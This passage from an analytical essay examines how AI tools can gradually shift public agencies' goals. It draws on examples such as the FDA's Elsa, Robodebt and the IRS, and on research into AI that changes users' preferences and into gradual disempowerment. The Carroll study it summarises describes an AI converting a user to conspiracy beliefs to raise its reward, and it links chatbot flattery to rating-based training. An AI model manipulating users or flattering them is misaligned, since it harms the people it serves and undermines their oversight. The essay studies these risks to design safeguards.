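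Nothing in that exchange shows that reviewers had begun to accept weaker evidence about medicines. But the agency had announced the time saved without an error rate, and it could come to judge the tool by speed rather than accuracy. By that measure, a reviewer who takes an extra day to check every study makes the tool look less successful.

AISI has the same problem because it uses language models to grade other models' answers. For example, it used one to sort responses to questions about crime into refusals, insubstantial help and substantial help. An unreliable grader could make a dangerous model look safe, and staff who relied on it might gradually stop reading the answers. In July 2025 the institute published a statistical method for measuring how reliable such graders are. It has since released Transect, a tool that helps people follow what an AI agent did during a test and check their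 interpretation against the full record. The FDA could similarly have experienced reviewers recheck a random sample of Elsa's summaries and publish how many contained a serious error.

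## Keeping AI faithful to institutions whose goals can change

Rechecking a sample of Elsa's summaries would help the FDA only as long as the agency still cares whether they are accurate. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, usually assumes that what people want is fixed. If using an AI changes what an institution wants, the AI can follow every instruction and still lead the institution away from its original purpose.

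Suppose the managers in the worked model had asked an AI each year to plan the work they considered most valuable. As their priorities shifted toward payroll comparisons, its plans would have shifted too. The AI would never have disobeyed or misled anyone, and the managers would have been satisfied.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI in general. A system can match its specification perfectly, values included, and still make things worse, because people and institutions adapt to it. In one of the paper's scenarios, radiologists who trained with an AI miss the same things it does. They confirm its suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations.

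Having one's goals change is different from losing the power to act. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who keeps the same goals but becomes less able to reach them without an AI adviser. It leaves for future work the case of someone who can still act freely but whose goals have changed, as with the satisfied managers.

### An AI that can change what its user wants

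Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI that can change the goals it is meant to serve. Engineers usually train an AI to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores each action. In this paper, the formula depends on the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, which the AI's actions can change. The same action can then score differently before and after the AI has influenced the person.

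In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob is not a conspiracy theorist at first, and he scores being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and as a believer he scores the same content at +100. If the AI does nothing, he stays as he was, which can count as 0. Over three steps, the best choice depends on which Bob does the scoring:

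| Who scores the steps | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 | Conspiracy theories |

Scoring each step by what Bob wants at that moment rewards the AI for converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems trained on clicks work roughly like this. Scoring every step by what Bob wants at the end is worse, because converting him then raises the AI's score within a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this second method to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, and think it may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

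Bob's original preferences give a sensible answer here only because he started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he came to doubt them, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences might not help, since a believer would ask for more conspiracy theories.

Serving someone's original preferences may not even preserve them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. An AI serves this ambition by encouraging him until he becomes a poet, and he then finds he hates being one.

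We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob should count. Suppose the −100 came from tax officials who dread having their decisions reviewed, and the +100 from the same officials after an AI had got them used to review. The numbers would be the same, but most people would favor the later officials' view. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences to serve, and find that each either rewards influence that people might object to or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One rule uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI, but nobody can observe what an agency would have wanted if it had never bought its software. The most cautious rule allows only actions that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction, so in Bob's case the AI would do nothing.

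The worked model of a benefits agency produces the same disagreement. Without an anchor, the agency's weight on payroll comparisons drifts from 0.5 to 0.93 in ten years. The tenth year's work scores lower than the original 50 comparisons and five visits by the original weights (2.09 against 2.76), but higher by the new weights (4.19 against 3.75). The earlier managers would therefore call the change a decline, and the later ones would call it progress.

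Bob's AI scores higher by changing him, but nobody trained MiDAS or the IRS's selection models to please officials. Reverse adaptation can happen without that incentive, so removing the incentive would not prevent it. Training a language model on its users' approval could create the incentive, because managers who come to value what the model does well will give it better ratings.

The other, more encouraging difference is that when an agency changes, legislators, judges and claimants may still hold it to its original goal, whereas nobody is left to speak for Bob's earlier preferences once he has changed.

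### States that depend less on their citizens

Those outsiders can help only if the state has a reason to listen to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, better known by its earlier title, "Gradual Disempowerment", that AI could weaken that reason. People influence a state by voting, but also because it needs them to work, pay taxes and staff its offices. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that economies and states serve human interests mostly because humans are so useful to them, so we should expect them to serve those interests less when human thinking stops being useful, even without a sudden takeover.

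*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how government officials might treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more of it to AI. People would then lose the skills they need to object, although they would keep all their formal rights. Each step is plausible, but the argument is conceptual and does not show how likely the whole sequence is.

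Sceptics doubt that people have much control to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control, and expects checks and balances to last because American and Chinese AIs are unlikely to collude. A comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* notes that even a large majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a particular data centre switched off. *Gradual Empowerment?* does not fully address the concern, because a state could stop needing its citizens even if AIs did not collude.

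Replying in more detail, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own capital and could tax AI's earnings. Since a few people would own most of the capital, it considers concentration of power a likelier danger than everyone losing power. Leaders would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them, unless the AI was misaligned. Because the process would be gradual, people could deal with problems as they appeared. The post adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

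Defenders of the original argument answer that formal power does not guarantee real power. HMRC collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how it does so. But English kings noticed they were losing that power, and Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament and was executed. Modern states also spend large sums on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. This is only mildly reassuring, since pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution.

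For public agencies, the weakest part of the sceptical reply is the hope that people will deal with problems as they appear. This worked reasonably well at the IRS, which cut its audits of poor families after years of criticism. But it only works if someone with influence still sees the result as a problem, and when an agency's goals have shifted, its managers have come to like the result.

Chin and colleagues address this danger more directly, because their definition of control includes setting goals as well as reaching them. They warn against letting AI formulate an organisation's strategy, because it tends to favour what is easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue or market share. An organisation that adopts the AI's proposals may drift from its values without making any decision that looks clearly wrong. They suggest that AI could help set low-level goals, which people can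 check soon afterwards, but should only provide analysis when people choose high-level ones.

However, their definition does not settle whether a drift is bad. An agency that has come to want only payroll comparisons, and gets them, can still set goals and reach them. Chin and colleagues therefore ask who is in control, since the legislature may have lost control while the agency kept it. Whether that matters depends on whether the agency had any right to change the goal.

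### Learning a better goal or adopting a cruder one

Institutions should sometimes change their goals because of what they learn from using a new tool. The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people find out what an end is worth partly by pursuing it, so they cannot sensibly settle on it before considering the means. He borrowed a story from the essayist Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They enjoy it so much that they keep building houses and burning them down to get more. Someone who considered only the value of the pork, and not the loss of the houses, would see nothing wrong with this.

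James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued in his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness" that people and organisations often discover what they want by acting. Theories of choice usually assume that people know their goals before they act. March recommended treating goals as hypotheses and practising "playfulness", meaning deliberately relaxing the rules for a while to see what else might work.

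If Dewey and March are right, some of what looks like reverse adaptation is just learning. An agency might start comparing payroll records to save money, discover that claimants much prefer this to home visits, and come to value the visits less for that reason.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a less welcome process, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and perhaps half-formed values encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts basing their decisions on that instead. For example, a person might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring mainly about their step count. Besides objecting that such numbers are inaccurate, Nguyen argues that a measure designed for everyone will not fit one person's life very well, and that people who adopt it unchanged have stopped working out for themselves what matters.

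That complaint applies less well to a public office, where officials should not tailor the goals to their own lives and claimants benefit from a common standard. But someone still has to ask whether the standard serves its purpose. Dewey and Nguyen might therefore disagree about an agency that has nearly stopped visiting people, until they knew why. The managers were learning if they had compared what visits and payroll checks did for claimants, but the report had captured their values if they forgot about visits because it had no column for them.

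### Redesigning institutions on purpose

Some researchers think institutions are adapting to AI too slowly. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White propose "reverse alignment", a large and deliberate effort to redesign institutions, skills and laws so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. They compare this to factories that redesigned their work around small electric motors rather than replacing a steam engine with an electric one.

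The term "reverse alignment problem" is confusing because *The message hidden within the pattern* (2026) uses it to mean nearly the opposite, which is making people more like machines so that machines can deal with them. That is much closer to what Winner meant by reverse adaptation.

Weyl and colleagues plainly do not want that. They call for permanent audit trails for government decisions made with AI, and for legal models that citizens could use to contest those decisions. They also want legislatures to rebuild their expertise. The US Congress reduced its own in 1995 when it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment. Yet they write that organisations "must be redesigned around what AI makes possible". Denmark did roughly this with its debt laws, and in doing so removed some debtors' protections.

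According to RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, one of the proposal's co-authors told an online event in August 2026 that institutions take the shape of their era's dominant technology. Even if they do, it does not follow that they should. A minority of participants preferred ways of organising that do not depend on advanced computing, and saw reliance on AI as a risk.

One of Weyl and colleagues' own examples shows that deliberate design can also go wrong. India Stack, a set of shared digital services, gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking and let the government pay them directly. But when its biometric identity checks failed, some of the most vulnerable people went without food rations or pensions.

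### Criteria for a legitimate change

No formula can settle whether an institution's earlier or later goal should count, so it makes more sense to judge how the goal changed. The arguments so far suggest asking whether anyone noticed the change, whether the people entitled to decide on it made that decision, and whether they could still reverse it.

Someone needs to notice when a goal fades, because a change nobody notices cannot be the result of learning. They have to notice early or be outside the office, since staff whose priorities have already shifted will tend to approve of the result, as Bob does after his conversion.

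In a public agency, the people entitled to change a goal are usually legislators, or ministers acting within the law. They may reasonably choose a goal partly because software can handle it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, similarly argues that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, and that it disempowers someone only if it distorts what they believe, value or do. Trivedi and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving decisions about goals to those entitled to make them. When decisions bypass public deliberation, people may stop accepting the arrangement and begin to resist or avoid it.

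Reversal has to be possible in practice as well as in law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the authority to switch a system off but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

The earlier cases fare differently under these criteria. Denmark's parliament openly rewrote its debt laws to suit a computer, so it noticed and decided on the change, although reversing it would now also mean altering the software. British ministers chose to base the benefit cap on earnings received, which reduced single mothers' awards when a payday fell on a weekend, an effect nobody had chosen. Robodebt did worst, because the proposal that went to the cabinet committee no longer mentioned averaging.

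The three criteria can show whether a goal is really the institution's own, but not whether it is good, so a change can meet all three and still be unjust. If the Dutch parliament had knowingly voted for the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits, the rule would have been more legitimate but just as harsh on the families it ruined.

### Helping people notice

An agency can measure the work that automation tends to displace. The best evidence is the IRS's random audits, which found unreported business income that a search for overclaimed credits would miss. A benefits agency could likewise visit a random sample of claimants each year, regardless of what their payroll records showed.

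Random checks bother honest people and take staff away from cases that would recover more money, so an agency short of funds will be tempted to drop them. The measure can also become a proxy itself. If the agency reports the number of visits, staff can shorten each one. A legal duty to continue the measurement visits might also prolong them long after everyone had good reasons to stop.

Appeals can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they change policy only if the agency treats them as evidence about its rules. The Johnson case led to new regulations, whereas the tribunal rulings against Robodebt changed only the debts of the people who had appealed. Publishing those rulings, and requiring DHS to explain why it was keeping a rule that the tribunal had repeatedly rejected, would have made averaging harder to continue. It would also have required money for legal help and more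 of officials' time.

Even a good appeals process misses most mistakes. Nobody had appealed the fraud findings that Michigan later reviewed, and most of them were wrong. Formal channels also limit what people can say. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a "legibility trap", in which institutions recognise public input only in forms they can count and audit, such as attendance figures or coded feedback. This excludes objections to the institution's own power. An appeal form might, for example, let a claimant dispute the size of a debt but not the method used to calculate it. Making consultation compulsory does not solve the problem, because someone still has to document it.

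Appeals can also protect a bad rule, because judges normally apply the law as they understand it. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule presumably looked more secure after courts had approved it for years.

### Leaving the goal to those entitled to set it

Legislators can restate what a programme is for and make the agency report on it. The evidence for this is encouraging, but there is little of it. Such an anchor limited the drift in the worked model, but that model is invented. Washington's legislature strengthened the supportive aims of a foster care system that already favoured support. Statements of purpose may also have little effect. Denmark declared that technology was not an objective in itself, yet officials still encouraged ministries to replace discretion with fixed rules.

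A more precise statement would bind the agency more tightly, but it would risk the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe by holding officials to what legislators believed before anyone had used the system. Legislators also have limited time, so they may ask the agency to draft the statement, giving the agency a chance to write its new goal into law.

Another safeguard is to separate the people who set the goal from those who run the system. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) borrows the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between decisions about authority and rules for everyday operations. Törnberg wants people to decide the purposes and acceptable risks while AI agents choose how to carry out the work. The proposal concerns large groups of AI agents and still needs testing, but agencies that use AI could divide the work similarly.

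Australia already had such a division between DSS, which made welfare policy, and DHS. It broke down over Robodebt when a DHS manager misled the DSS officials who had objected to averaging. Whoever sets the goal therefore needs direct access to the system and enough expertise to inspect it, which means paying for a second group of specialists. Törnberg similarly argues that appeals may repeat the original bias unless they are truly independent.

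Another, less obvious drawback of separation is that a distant legislature may keep a bad mandate simply because nobody has told it what the staff who handle cases have learned.

### Keeping reversal affordable

An expiry date forces legislators to decide again, but they may have little choice by then. Denmark's parliament, for instance, extended its suspension of time limits on public debts while the old software was still running. Legislators can realistically refuse to renew a system only if something else can do its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures.

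Chin and colleagues suggest introducing AI in small, reversible steps, as if promoting an employee, and going back a step when it does worse than whatever it replaced. They cite the payments company Klarna, which reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna began hiring people again. But Klarna had a strong reason to notice the decline because its customers could take their business elsewhere, which benefit claimants usually can't do.

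These precautions are expensive. An agency has to pay people to practise work that software normally does, and suppliers may charge more for a contract that could end early. Expiry dates can also end useful systems or legal protections if a divided legislature fails to renew them.

Governments can make reversal easier by not counting savings until they occur. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands found that predicted savings or the need to recover money had distorted officials' work. HMRC's chief executive linked changes in its child benefit checks with a shortfall in promised savings. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of forecasts from that of politicians' general wish to save money. Without forecasts, finance ministries would find it harder to plan and might refuse to fund checks that would easily pay for themselves.

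A compromise would be to count only savings that an independent reviewer has confirmed in a trial. A forecast should also lapse when the agency changes the method it was based on, as HMRC did after its pilot. Ministers might still have an informal target in mind, which an auditor would find harder to detect than a line in the budget.

Making the state pay for its mistakes would change which cases are worth pursuing. In an invented example, a check costs £50 and recovers £1,000 if the claimant was overpaid. If mistakes cost the agency nothing, it gains on average by pursuing anyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of owing money. If it has to pay £500 to each person it wrongly pursues, it gains on average only when the chance is above about 37 per cent.

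In Los Angeles, where the county bears the cost of wrong predictions, the homelessness programme has not moved toward control, though it also has no power to fine anyone. Michigan and Australia eventually paid compensation for their mistakes, but much too late to influence the officials who had designed the checks. To influence officials, compensation would need to be paid quickly and from the agency's own budget. But each admitted mistake would then cost the agency money, so it might fight claims it would otherwise have settled. It might also stop pursuing people who probably do owe money, and a legislature that later wanted firmer enforcement would first have to lower the compensation.
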